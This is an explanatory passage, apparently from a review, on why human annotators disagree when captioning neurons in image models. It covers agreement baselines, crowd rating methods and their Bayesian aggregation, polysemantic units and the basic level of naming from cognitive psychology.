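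Photographs of people tended to have higher specificity, and photographs of generic buildings or blue skies tended to have lower. Descriptions were also slightly more consistent when the objects were larger. The average length of the descriptions made no difference for photographs (a rank correlation of −0.02), so the longer captions of the Places365 ResNet152 may not explain its low score. MILANNOTATIONS also supports this, because the ImageNet AlexNet has the longest captions and the third-highest agreement.

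Jas and Parikh also tested whether a photograph's specificity score would change with new descriptions. They collected another five sentences for each of 222 photographs and measured specificity again. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.54, although different raters of the *same* sentences agreed at 0.76. Much of a photograph's score therefore depends on who describes it. MILANNOTATIONS has only three captions per unit, which makes a single unit's score even less stable. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate how reliability changes with the number of measurements, would reduce 0.54 to about 0.4 for three captions. This rough estimate assumes that captions of units vary as much as captions of photographs do. Averages over hundreds of units would be much more stable.

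Larger studies used MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with five captions each. In *Crisscrossed Captions*, Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues (2020) had raters score the similarity of caption pairs from 0 to 5, with five ratings per pair. For example, "A bird sitting on top of a park bench" and "An empty park bench sitting in front of trees" scored 2.2. Many pairs that described the same photograph scored below 3, the researchers' threshold for a match. For one such photograph, one person described the furniture and a colourful rug, while another described a dog on a leather sofa. The researchers also found captions of different photographs that were more similar to each other than to other captions of their own photographs. The same may happen with captions of units, which is another reason to want a chance baseline.

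In *What's in a Caption?*, Chan, Myers and colleagues (2022) used automatic scores instead. They picked one human caption at random for each photograph, scored it against the remaining captions, and averaged the results over 750 repetitions. For MS-COCO, the averages were 0.15 on BLEU, 0.23 on METEOR, 0.44 on ROUGE (which is based on the longest sequence of words in common) and 0.79 on CIDEr.

The METEOR score of 0.23 equals the average agreement in MILANNOTATIONS, but the two scores are on different scales, so the match is meaningless. The tasks also differ, since MS-COCO captions describe one whole scene and average 11.3 tokens, more than twice the length of those in MILANNOTATIONS. Chan and colleagues found that a human caption scores higher on most measures when there are more captions to compare it with, and MS-COCO provides four, compared with two in MILANNOTATIONS.

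Chan and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they use the same kind of embedding. The captions for one cooking video in their paper have an average mpnet distance of 0.58. If this is a cosine distance, as their description suggests, the average similarity is 0.42, compared with 0.12 for the 103 selected ResNet152 units. These figures suggest that people agreed much more about the video than about the units. But the researchers chose this single video as an illustration, and 0.12 is surprisingly low for units selected because at least two of their captions were similar.

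Only the seven agreement scores from Hernandez and colleagues are nearly comparable, because the same procedure produced them all, and even they lack a chance baseline for each network. The studies of photographs show that people often disagree when they describe one ordinary picture with nothing highlighted, so some of the disagreement about units may have little to do with neurons. To find out how much, someone would have to take three short captions per photograph and score them with the same language model and rescaling as the captions of units.

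## Do people agree more when they only judge a caption?

People can agree well when they only judge a caption, but crowd workers often don't. Three researchers marked which images showed a given concept for ten units, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.774. Crowd workers who did the same task for the same units reached 0.395. In a larger study, where programs wrote the captions, the crowd's kappa was 0.274 for one network and 0.191 for another.

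Judging a caption removes one source of disagreement because the words are already chosen. A writer has to notice what the images share, decide how general to be and find the words, whereas judges can disagree only about what the images show or what the words cover. The two workers who wrote "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes" for one unit might each have accepted the other's caption.

### Early checks of unit labels

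In the 2014 study of scene classifiers, workers named the theme of a unit's 60 images and then marked the images that did not fit. Zhou and colleagues called the share of fitting images the unit's precision, and for one analysis they kept only units with a precision above 75%. Each worker judged their own caption. A worker who wrote "objects" could have accepted all 60 images, while one who wrote "wheels" for the same unit might have rejected ten. Precision therefore measures how well one person's phrase covers the images, not whether a second person would have accepted that phrase.

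Raters in the 2017 Network Dissection study gave yes-or-no judgments of phrases they had not written. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out a weakness of this design, which later studies also used. Raters see only the images that activate the unit most strongly, so they can tell whether a phrase fits those images but not whether other images that fit the phrase would also activate the unit. They would accept "animals", for example, as a description of a unit that responds only to peacocks.

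Raters can agree when they judge captions even if they would have written different ones, because accepting one caption doesn't rule out another. For example, two raters could both accept "animals" and "peacocks" for the same unit, even if one would have written "animals" and the other "peacocks".

### Rating four captions for the same unit

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, which introduced the captioning program Describe-and-Dissect, reports a larger rating study. Mechanical Turk workers saw the ten images that activated a unit most strongly, together with four captions from different programs. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each caption described most of the images, then picked the best caption. Three workers judged each of 1,000 units, 800 from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 200 from a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, for a total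 of 3,000 responses.

The researchers used the last question as a consistency check. They discarded a response if the worker's choice for best caption was not among the captions that worker had rated highest. Of the responses, 1,744 of 2,400 for ResNet-50 and 443 of 600 for ResNet-18 passed, so about 27% failed. Each worker had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%.

With a failure rate of 27%, many careless responses could still have passed. Someone who answered every question at random would pass 36% of the time, partly because ties for the highest rating are common. If all the failures came from such people, they would have given about 42% of all responses, and about a fifth of the responses that passed would be random.

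But the check only roughly tests whether workers paid attention. A worker who gives all four captions the same rating always passes, even if they paid no attention, and an attentive worker can fail. In one example from the study, the captions were "blinds", "grid", "Red and white colored objects" and "monochrome patterns". A worker might be sure that "grid" describes most of the images and slightly less sure about "blinds", but still pick "blinds" as the best caption because it is more informative.

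Among the valid responses for ResNet-50, captions from Describe-and-Dissect had an average rating of 4.15, compared with 3.14 to 3.67 for the other programs. Workers picked them as best 51% of the time. These figures don't show whether the three workers who saw the same unit agreed. All three could have preferred Describe-and-Dissect for about half of the units, or they could have split on nearly every unit. Two workers who chose independently at the overall rates would pick the same caption about 35% of the time, so only a higher rate would indicate real agreement.

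Some units may also have had no good caption to agree on. In a smaller comparison in the same paper, volunteers rated captions for 200 units, with two evaluations per unit. The researchers excluded units that the raters considered uninterpretable, which seems to have removed 124 of the 400 evaluations. The paid workers' form had no option to mark a unit as uninterpretable, so they had to give four ratings and pick a winner even if none of the captions made sense to them.

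### Ticking the images that show a concept

In *Beyond Top Activations*, a revised and larger version of their 2025 study, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed each rater a caption and 15 images, and asked them to tick the images that showed the concept in the caption. They did not ask raters about the units. The researchers then correlated the raters' answers with the unit's activations. A caption scores well if its concept tends to be present in images that activate the unit strongly and absent from the rest.

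The researchers wanted this correlation for a whole collection of 50,000 images, where having three people judge every image would cost about $600 per caption. They therefore showed raters a sample. A uniform sample would contain hardly any examples of a rare concept, so they favoured images that were likely to affect the correlation most. The ideal probability of choosing image $x$ is

$$q(x) \propto |\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)|$$

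where $\bar a(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\bar c(x)$ the presence of the concept, both measured as distances from their averages. Nobody knows $\bar c(x)$ in advance, so the researchers estimated it with SigLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. When they calculated the correlation, they gave less weight to images that this method had made more likely to appear.

They first tested the procedure on ten ResNet-50 units, using captions whose correct answers they could look up in ImageNet's labels. Nine raters judged each of 600 images per unit, giving 54,000 judgements. In the main study, five programs captioned 100 randomly chosen units from each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B-16. Three raters judged each of 180 images per caption for all 1,000 captions. The 540,000 judgements cost $2,160 in total.

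The researchers recruited workers in the United States who met the same experience requirements as in the Describe-and-Dissect study. They paid $0.05 for a set of 15 images, and a set took about 15 seconds in their own tests.

In the validation test, raters contradicted the ImageNet label about 23% of the time. When a concept is rare, errors at this rate can produce far more wrong ticks than correct ones. If 50 of the 50,000 images show the concept, raters would correctly tick about 38 of them, but they would also tick about 11,500 images that don't show it.

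### Combining the ratings

To reduce the effect of these errors, the researchers used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the concept was really present. Suppose $k$ of $m$ raters tick an image. Let $\eta$ be the raters' error rate and $\pi$ the prior, meaning the probability that the concept is present before anyone has looked. Then

$$P(\text{present}\mid k)=\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}}{\pi(1-\eta)^k\eta^{m-k}+(1-\pi)\eta^k(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

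For example, two of three raters tick an image for "lizard". With an error rate of 23%, the calculation runs as follows:

1. If there is a lizard, two raters were right and one was wrong. A given combination of this kind has a probability of 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.136.
2. If there is no lizard, two were wrong and one was right, which has a probability of 0.23 × 0.23 × 0.77, or 0.041.
3. The researchers set the prior at 5%. Multiplying by it gives 0.05 × 0.136 = 0.0068 for a lizard and 0.95 × 0.041 = 0.0387 for no lizard.
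4. The probability of a lizard is 0.0068 / (0.0068 + 0.0387), or about 15%.

So the image probably shows no lizard, although most of the raters thought it did. Two mistaken ticks are more likely than a lizard when lizards are rare. The table compares this estimate with simpler ways of combining three ratings.

| Ticks out of three | Average | Majority vote | Bayes, 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
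| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |

In a second version, the prior is SigLIP's estimate for the image. If SigLIP's estimate of the probability of a lizard were 60%, two ticks out of three would raise it to 83%. This version had the lowest error in the tests, but its result depends partly on a model's estimate as well as people's judgements.

Both versions assume that every image has a correct answer and that a rater who departs from it has made an error. That is reasonable for "lizard" but harder to defend for "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", which one of the programs wrote for a ResNet-50 unit. Two careful people can disagree about whether that phrase applies to a picture of a lawn, and the formula would still count one of them as wrong.

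### Scores moved more than the order

The method of combining ratings strongly affected the programs' scores. This table gives the average correlation between the raters' answers and the units' activations.

| Program | ResNet-50, majority | ResNet-50, 5% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT, majority | ViT, 5% prior | ViT, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.121 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
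| CLIP-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

On the ViT units, Linear Explanations scores more than twice as high with one prior as with the other, but it ranks first in all six columns. The researchers conclude that the programs' order is quite consistent even though their scores vary a lot.

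The choice of prior affects first place less than the other ranks. MAIA, a language-model agent that can run its own experiments on a unit, ranks last on the ViT units with the 5% prior but third with the SigLIP prior. On ResNet-50, INVERT, which builds its captions from class labels, ranks below CLIP-Dissect with the 5% prior but above it with the SigLIP prior.

Even first place is uncertain from the human ratings alone. With the 5% prior, a significance test for Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect gave p-values of 0.06 on ResNet-50 and 0.43 on ViT. The lead was clear only with the SigLIP prior, which might favour Linear Explanations because that method also uses a SigLIP model to choose its captions. Results were similar with the newer SigLIP 2, but the two models may well share the same biases.

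### How much is careless or inexpert work?

The researchers measured agreement at each stage of the study with Fleiss' kappa:

| Raters | Captions | Units | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the researchers | from ImageNet labels | 10 from ResNet-50 | 0.774 |
| Crowd, nine per image | from ImageNet labels | the same 10 | 0.395 |
| Crowd, three per image | written by programs | 100 from ResNet-50 | 0.274 |
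| Crowd, three per image | written by programs | 100 from ViT-B-16 | 0.191 |

The first two rows give the best estimate of how much careless or ignorant mistakes lower agreement. The crowd's kappa was 0.605 short of perfect agreement and the researchers' was 0.226 short. If the researchers made no such mistakes, the crowd's mistakes account for about 63% of its shortfall. That could be too high, because the researchers had designed the task and may have shared a sense of what should count as a match. They also rated far fewer images, 150 samples each, and kappa can change with the choice of images.

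Inattention is unlikely to explain all the crowd's errors. If every rater had a 23% chance of misjudging each image, whatever it showed, two raters would both be right or both be wrong about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). If half the images showed the concept, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.29. Any other mix would lower kappa. The actual value was 0.395, so the raters must have shared some errors, either by getting the same images wrong or by mostly erring in one direction, for instance by missing concepts that were present.

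The researchers also tried a model in which each image has its own error rate, and fitted the distribution of these rates to the raters' answers. The average is again 23%. Under this model, a typical rater was more likely to be wrong than right on about one image in eight. Random clicking would not produce such images, but a lack of knowledge could, for example if most raters can't tell two similar animals apart, and so could mistakes in ImageNet's labels. The researchers acknowledge that the labels contain errors and ambiguities, although they chose classes they thought were less ambiguous.

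The clarity of the concept probably also matters. In the 2025 version of the study, Oikarinen and colleagues used only five units with clear concepts such as "lizard", and the error rate was 13%. It rose to 23% when they doubled the number of units. The choice of images also changed between the two versions, so the comparison is loose.

The drop from 0.395 to 0.274 and 0.191 is harder to blame on carelessness, since there is no obvious reason workers would have been less careful in the main study, but the captions were different. The researchers suggest that poor captions caused some of the disagreement, and mention that MAIA sometimes wrote "Undetermined Selectivity", which nobody can match to particular images.

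Kappa may have dropped partly because the programs' captions named rarer things than the captions in the validation test. With the same 23% error rate, kappa is 0.29 if half of the images show the concept but only 0.13 if a tenth of them do. The researchers did not rate any of the programs' captions themselves, so it is unclear how much careful judges would have agreed about them.

### Why these figures cannot be subtracted from caption scores

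The crowd's kappa of 0.395 can't be compared with the average rescaled BERTScore of 0.23 in MILANNOTATIONS, because the two scales start from different baselines. So we can't subtract the disagreement between judges from the disagreement between caption writers to work out how much of the latter is about wording and how much is about what people see.

The 63% doesn't apply to captions either. The workers on MILANNOTATIONS faced looser entry requirements, so the data probably includes careless captions, but a careless caption affects agreement differently from a careless tick. Someone who hurries through a captioning task may write "animals", which is vague but often correct, while hurrying through a ticking task tends to produce plain errors.

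The tasks also differ in what counts as agreement. Three people could all tick the same images for "snakes" and all tick the same images for "long, thin objects", which would give a kappa of 1 for each caption. But if they were asked to write a caption, one might write "snakes" and another "long, thin objects". Three people might also all write "red objects" for a unit and then disagree about whether an orange car fits the caption.

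## What happens to captions when a neuron responds to several unrelated things?

When a unit responds to several unrelated things, annotators can write quite different captions for it and all be right. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. A common explanation is that a layer has to represent more concepts than it has units, so several concepts share one unit.

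An annotator who has one sentence to describe such a unit can list the things, name only one of them, or use a general phrase that covers them all. One worker on MILANNOTATIONS wrote "heads and balloons", which doesn't indicate whether the two have anything in common. "Heads" alone would leave out the balloons, and "round things" would also cover plates and coins, which may not activate the unit. Annotators who choose different options will use few of the same words, even if they noticed the same things.

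### One shape or several kinds of object?

Hernandez and colleagues print the captions "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes" for unit 1335 in the last residual layer of the ResNet152 trained on ImageNet. These captions seem to show all three approaches. The worker who wrote "brown snakes" may have picked out the same animals that another worker included in a list.

Whether this unit is polysemantic depends on how one classifies the things that activate it. Chains and snakes are unrelated, but they have the same shape, so "long, thin objects" could be a complete description. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) describes a similar case, a unit that responds to cats and dogs. It has one theme if both are classed as mammals and two if they are classed by species. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models,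 reserves "polysemantic" for neurons whose themes are unrelated, such as dice and poetry. It calls a neuron "faceted" if its themes share a meaning, as knives, forks and spoons do, but notes that "shared meaning" is subjective.

Unit 1335 more likely detects a shape than an arbitrary mix of objects, because an arbitrary mix would be unlikely to include several that look alike. But ImageNet contains many species of snake, so the unit could be a snake detector that sometimes responds to chains and poles by mistake.

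One way to investigate is to check which units in the previous layer caused each activation. Let $q$ be the list of activations in the previous layer and $W_u$ the weights that connect them to unit $u$. In the layers that Bağcı and colleagues analyse, the unit's activation before the final non-linear step is $W_u^\top q + b_u$, where $b_u$ is a constant. The contribution of each earlier unit is then its weight times its activation:

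$$c = W_u \odot q$$

Suppose three earlier units detect parallel edges, scales and metal links. If their hypothetical contributions to unit 1335 are (5, 1, 0) for a snake and (5, 0, 1) for a chain, the two lists have a cosine of 0.96, and parallel edges drive the unit in both cases. If the contributions are (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 5), the cosine is 0.04, which suggests two separate mechanisms. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis of unit 1335. Even separate mechanisms would not prove that the unit responds to unrelated things, since a network could detect long, thin objects in general by adding the outputs of a snake detector and a chain detector.

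### Disagreement without mistakes

Agreement can be low even when every annotator is right. Suppose a unit has four facets, or kinds of thing that activate it, and each annotator names two of them at random. The overlap between two captions is the number of facets named in both divided by the number named in either.

There are six ways to choose two facets out of four. Once the first annotator has chosen, the second can do one of three things:

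- choose the same two facets (1 way in 6), which gives an overlap of 1
- choose one of them and one new facet (4 ways in 6), which gives an overlap of 1/3
- choose the other two facets (1 way in 6), which gives an overlap of 0

The expected overlap is therefore

$$\frac{1}{6}\cdot 1 + \frac{4}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6}\cdot 0 = \frac{7}{18} \approx 0.39$$

The result depends on how many facets each annotator names. The last column uses F1, with facets in place of words.

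| Facets named by each annotator | Expected overlap | Expected F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 7/18 ≈ 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5/8 ≈ 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

If a neuron responds to four unrelated things and three annotators each name two of them at random, together they will name 3.5 of the four on average, because the chance that all three leave out a given one is only 1 in 8. Their captions disagree because each is incomplete, but together they describe the neuron almost fully.

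General phrases lower the overlap further. If one of the three annotators writes "various things" and the others name two facets each, only one of the three pairs of captions can overlap, and the average overlap drops to 0.13.

Three workers described one unit as "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". This case resembles the model. If each thing named counts as a facet, there are four facets, and the average overlap between pairs of captions is 0.42. But all three workers named plaid shirts, so they probably did not choose facets at random.

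Annotators agree more when one of a neuron's facets is easier to notice than the others. Suppose a neuron has four facets and each annotator names only one. If 70% of annotators name the same facet and 10% name each of the others, the chance that two annotators agree is 0.52 (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), compared with 0.25 if all four are equally likely to be named. Captions for a polysemantic neuron with one dominant theme can therefore be fairly consistent even though they all leave out the other things it responds to.

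### Dissimilar words within one caption

If a caption lists unrelated things, its words should have very different meanings, so Hernandez and colleagues looked for units that detect dissimilar concepts by comparing the words in their captions. They represented each word of a caption as a vector and took the greatest distance between any two, which they call the maximum word difference.

The researchers applied the measure to a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, using captions written by MILAN. Units whose captions contained very different words were more common in late layers. They then switched off units in order of their score, 2% at a time, measuring the network's accuracy after each step. Accuracy fell substantially less than when they did this in random order, so they concluded that units detecting dissimilar concepts appear to be less important.

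The position of these units could explain part of that result, because a random order also removes units from early layers, and everything later in the network depends on those. Comparing the units with random ones from the same layers would be a fairer test.

Another weakness is that the measure uses machine captions, so it can only reflect what MILAN's captions include. The caption for a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes leaves out the cupcakes, which would tend to lower that unit's score. Human captions would cause a similar problem. For unit 1335, "chains, poles and animals" would probably score higher than "brown snakes", although both describe the same images. Long captions also tend to score higher because they contain more pairs of words.

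Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether such units make a network easier to fool. They chose a unit whose caption mentioned both animals and vehicles, then pasted animals and vehicles into unrelated photographs. When they pasted in a military vehicle, the network classified the picture as "amphibian", and they present this as an animal-related mistake. But in ImageNet, "amphibian" is the class for amphibious vehicles, so this example doesn't show the network confusing a vehicle with an animal.

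Other evidence that polysemantic units are more common in late layers is also weak. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) took the 50 image patches that most strongly activated each unit of a ResNet-50 and sorted them into two to five clusters. Their index is high when the clusters are well separated, match different ImageNet classes and are easy to name. It was higher in the last block of layers than in the one before. But units in late layers respond more to whole classes of object, which could raise the index even for a unit that responds only to related things, such as two breeds of dog. The correction for chance is also doubtful. To estimate how separated clusters would be by chance, Gupta and Kumar rotated all the patches' vectors together, which leaves the distances between them unchanged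 and so preserves any real clusters.

### Giving a unit several captions

Researchers have tried to avoid choosing between a list, a single name and a general phrase by describing each theme separately. Compositional Explanations was an early attempt that used formulas such as "cat OR dog". *Beyond Top Activations* mentions a related method that divides a unit's range of activations into five parts and writes a formula for each. This can reveal themes that appear only at weaker activations, which would be missing from an exemplar set of the 15 images that activate the unit most strongly.

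Another approach is to sort the exemplars into clusters before anyone describes them. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) did this with the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit of an image model. One unit's images formed three clusters: apples, sports and a net-like pattern. For another unit, which responded to underwater scenes, the number of clusters depended on how far apart two images had to be to count as different. Raising that threshold merged all the images into a single concept. The method can make the threshold explicit, but someone still has to decide how similar two images must be to share a caption.

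Clustering also gives a rough idea of how common polysemantic units are. *PURE* (2024) split the exemplars of each of 2,048 units into two clusters and measured how much more alike the images within a cluster became. Similarity rose for most units, but markedly more for a few hundred. If those few hundred are the polysemantic units, they are a minority of the layer. They can't account for most of the disagreement if annotators also disagree about many other units.

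*DUNE* sorts exemplars by the contributions of earlier units, not by how the images look. Its clustering method infers the number of clusters from the data and leaves ambiguous examples unsorted. *DUNE* then replaces the unit with several subunits whose activations add up exactly to the original activation. An annotator could caption each subunit separately, but the subunits will have clear themes only if different themes depend on different earlier units.

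Describe-and-Dissect can produce several captions without clustering. It keeps its best candidate descriptions but drops any whose CLIP similarity to the top one is above 0.81. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* reports that the captions for one ResNet-50 unit covered polka dots, metal textures and the textures' mostly black-and-white coloring. The black-and-white caption adds a detail to the others rather than naming a third theme, so the number of captions is not a reliable count of a unit's themes.

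The most detailed results on multiple captions come from studies of language models. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) sorts 1,000 text excerpts that strongly activate a neuron into five clusters and has a language model describe each cluster. If the five descriptions are very different, the neuron counts as polysemantic. An earlier method had labelled one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, meaning it has a single theme, but PRISM's descriptions of it covered quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. *NeuronScope* (2026) also groups the text that activates a neuron before describing it, and argues that a single description hides the neuron's mixed behaviour.

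PRISM's descriptions were tested by generating text that matched each one and checking whether it activated the neuron more than ordinary text did. On this test, 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an older method that writes only one. But the average over all five was 0.65, about the same as the older method, so the advantage came from counting the best of five attempts. Polysemanticity showed no consistent trend with depth in these models.

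### Do polysemantic units draw less agreement?

Polysemantic units could plausibly cause people to disagree about captions, but no published study seems to have compared agreement on polysemantic and monosemantic units. Hernandez and colleagues report agreement only for each network as a whole.

Some studies have asked people how many themes they see in a unit's images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) showed Mechanical Turk workers the 20 image patches that most strongly activated a unit and asked whether they had one theme, two, three or more, or no common theme. As a check, workers also saw patches from either one clear unit or a mix of two clear units. The researchers discarded results with less than 72% accuracy on this check, which left 85 of 108. Even mixtures of clear units were therefore hard to recognise, or easy to get wrong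 through carelessness. The study used the answers to validate a computed polysemanticity score, not to test whether workers agreed less about polysemantic units.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), three people chose by majority vote which of two exemplar sets looked more focused on one thing. This too measures how coherent the images look, but people can still word their captions differently when a unit's images are coherent.

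Some evidence suggests that people pick out different parts of mixed content. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), raters judged whether 1,059 dimensions, each a pattern extracted from the activations of image models, reflected meaning, visual properties, both or neither. When the majority chose "both", 44% of the dissenting answers were "semantic" and 42% were "visual", leaving about 14% for "neither", whereas random answers would have been split evenly among the three. Dissenters mostly chose one part of the mixture, much as an annotator might caption only one of the things a neuron responds to. However, they were choosing from a fixed list, not writing captions.

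Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) came closest to testing this directly, in a small study called *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. They condensed a bird classifier's 4,096 late-layer activations into five features for each of 12 species. Five annotators then sorted highlighted photographs into named groups such as "eye" or "wing", without knowing which feature had produced each highlight.

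The researchers calculated the share of a feature's highlights that fell into its most common group, which they call purity. To measure agreement, they matched the groups of each pair of annotators one to one and calculated the share of highlights that the two had placed in matching groups. Purity was 0.77 and agreement was 0.96 for the red-winged blackbird, compared with 0.37 and 0.69 for the common tern. Across the 12 species, the published averages of the two measures have a correlation of about 0.91, so annotators agreed more about species whose features had clearer themes.

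This fits the idea that mixed features cause disagreement, but purity and agreement both come from the same groupings. Annotators who sort the highlights into only two or three large groups will tend to get high purity and high agreement, whatever the features are like. Some of the disagreement was about how finely to divide the highlights. When the researchers allowed one annotator's group to match several of another's, average agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.91. A feature that responds to both eyes and wings is still a bird feature, so the study provides little evidence about units that respond to things as different as dogs and violins.

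## Why do people name the same feature at different levels of generality?

A unit with one clear theme can still get different captions, because anything in a picture has several correct names. Two workers apparently wrote "a peacock" and "peacock tail feathers" for the same DINO unit. Both captions can be true of the same 15 images, as can the more general caption "birds".

People mostly choose the same level of generality when they name a whole object in a photograph. But captions for units cover parts, patterns and mixed sets of objects, for which the usual level is less obvious or doesn't exist.

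### The usual name for an object

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) studied nested categories, such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair". They called the middle one the basic level. It is the most general level at which the members still share many attributes, have similar shapes and are used with similar movements.

In one experiment, students wrote the names of pictured objects. Some students saw a single picture from each broad category, so "furniture" would have been enough to identify the chair. Others saw two kinds of every object, so they would have needed a name like "kitchen chair" to distinguish the two. Each of the 54 pictures got ten names per condition, apart from a few missing answers.

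| Level needed to tell the pictures apart | Broader names | Basic-level names | Narrower names | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 | 532 | 5 | 2 |
| Basic | 0 | 533 | 4 | 2 |
| Narrow | 1 | 530 | 5 | 4 |

Nearly 99% of the names were at the basic level, whatever the other pictures were. Other students from the same population recognised all the broader names and most of the narrower ones, so ignorance of those names doesn't explain the result.

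Rosch and colleagues explain the preference with "cue validity", which measures how well an attribute predicts a category. The total for a category $c$ is a sum over $A(c)$, the attributes that its members have in common:

$$V(c) = \sum_{x \in A(c)} P(c \mid x)$$

These invented figures compare "bird" with "peacock":

| Attribute | Bird | Peacock |
|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Beak | 1.00 | 0.05 |
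| Wings | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Eyespots on the tail | not shared by all birds | 1.00 |
| Total | 2.80 | 1.14 |

"Peacock" has a low total because peacocks share most of their attributes with other birds. "Animal" would also have a low total, because animals have few attributes in common.

The peacock, however, is a well-known exception. Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn introduced the term "entry level" in 1984 for the level at which a person first categorises an object they see. Potter and Hagmann (2014) write in *Banana or fruit?* that this is the basic level for most objects, but that people may recognise a familiar, unusual bird such as a peacock as a peacock before they think of it as a bird. A worker who wrote "a peacock" may therefore have used the first name that came to mind, without trying to be specific.

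The entry level also depends on the person. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that when naming things in their own field, experts used narrower names as often as basic-level ones. One participant in the 1976 study, a former airplane mechanic, listed far more attributes of airplanes than the other students did and pictured the planes from below, with their engines in view. Two Mechanical Turk workers, one a birdwatcher and the other a mechanic, might therefore caption the same unit differently even if both worked carefully.

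Psychologists still disagree about which level people perceive first. *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* (2009) argues that people recognise something as an animal faster than they recognise it as a bird. Potter and Hagmann showed people six pictures in a row for 13 to 80 milliseconds each and asked whether a named object had appeared. People were more accurate with basic-level names overall, but broader names worked better for 16 of the 64 objects. This dispute matters less for captions, since workers on MILANNOTATIONS had about two seconds per image and could choose their words after recognising what the image showed.

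### Why highlighted regions weaken the preference

A highlight may cover only part of an object and leave out the attributes that favour the basic level. Suppose a worker considers only the highlighted tail of a peacock, which shows feathers and eyespots but not the beak or wings. With the invented figures above, the total for "bird" falls from 2.80 to 1.00, while "peacock" keeps 1.05. The two names are now almost equally good, and the worker could also name the feathers. The highlight also leaves out the outline of the whole bird, which is another basis for the basic level.

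A worker also has to describe 15 images with one caption. If they show the legs of cows, dogs and herons, no basic-level animal name fits them all. The worker can use the broader word "animals", list several kinds or name the part they share. One worker wrote "the legs of animals" for such a unit, and another wrote "legs of birds and animals", apparently using "animals" in a sense that excludes birds.

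Rosch and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by selecting their categories carefully. They left out "animal", which people often use to mean "mammal", and "food", which cuts across other categories. They also left out parts of bodies and buildings, and kept only objects that all five judges placed in the same broader category. Their claims apply to concrete objects, so they don't predict what people will call a texture or an arrangement of lines. Many captions in MILANNOTATIONS describe things that the experiment excluded, such as legs, faces, food and patterns.

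The tasks also differed, since the students named one object at a time and the workers summarised a set of regions. *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task* notes that people categorise the same things differently depending on the instructions, the context and the task.

### Broader names, parts and patterns

Captions that differ in generality can be related in three ways. The examples come from the captions that Hernandez and colleagues printed, and each pair apparently describes the same unit.

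| Relation | First caption | Second caption |
|---|---|---|
| Broader and narrower | "carriages and old cars" | "antique cars" |
| Whole and part | "faces of people" | "bottom of human faces" |
| Object and pattern | "whiskers of animals and flowers" | "lines radiating out from a common nucleus" |

Anything that fits a narrow caption also fits a broader version of it, so both can correctly describe the same images. If all the images show antique cars, the captions "antique cars" and "old vehicles" are both correct, although "old vehicles" also suggests that the unit would respond to carriages.

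The peacock captions differ from such pairs because a tail feather is part of a peacock, not a kind of peacock. "A peacock" suggests that a peacock's head might activate the unit, while "peacock tail feathers" suggests that a loose feather would be enough. Both captions fit the images, but a picture of a peacock with its tail hidden could show which describes the unit better.

Whole objects and patterns don't belong to a single hierarchy. Whiskers can form radiating lines, but so can the spokes of a bicycle wheel, and a single whisker forms no such pattern. The third worker's caption for this unit, "items with many thin lines in a row", mentions objects only vaguely. It also describes a different pattern from lines spreading from a centre, so part of this disagreement may be about what the workers saw, though the images may contain both patterns.

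By a rough count, at least seven of the 12 units that Hernandez and colleagues used as examples have two captions related in one of these ways. They chose the examples, so the count doesn't show how common these relations are in the whole dataset.

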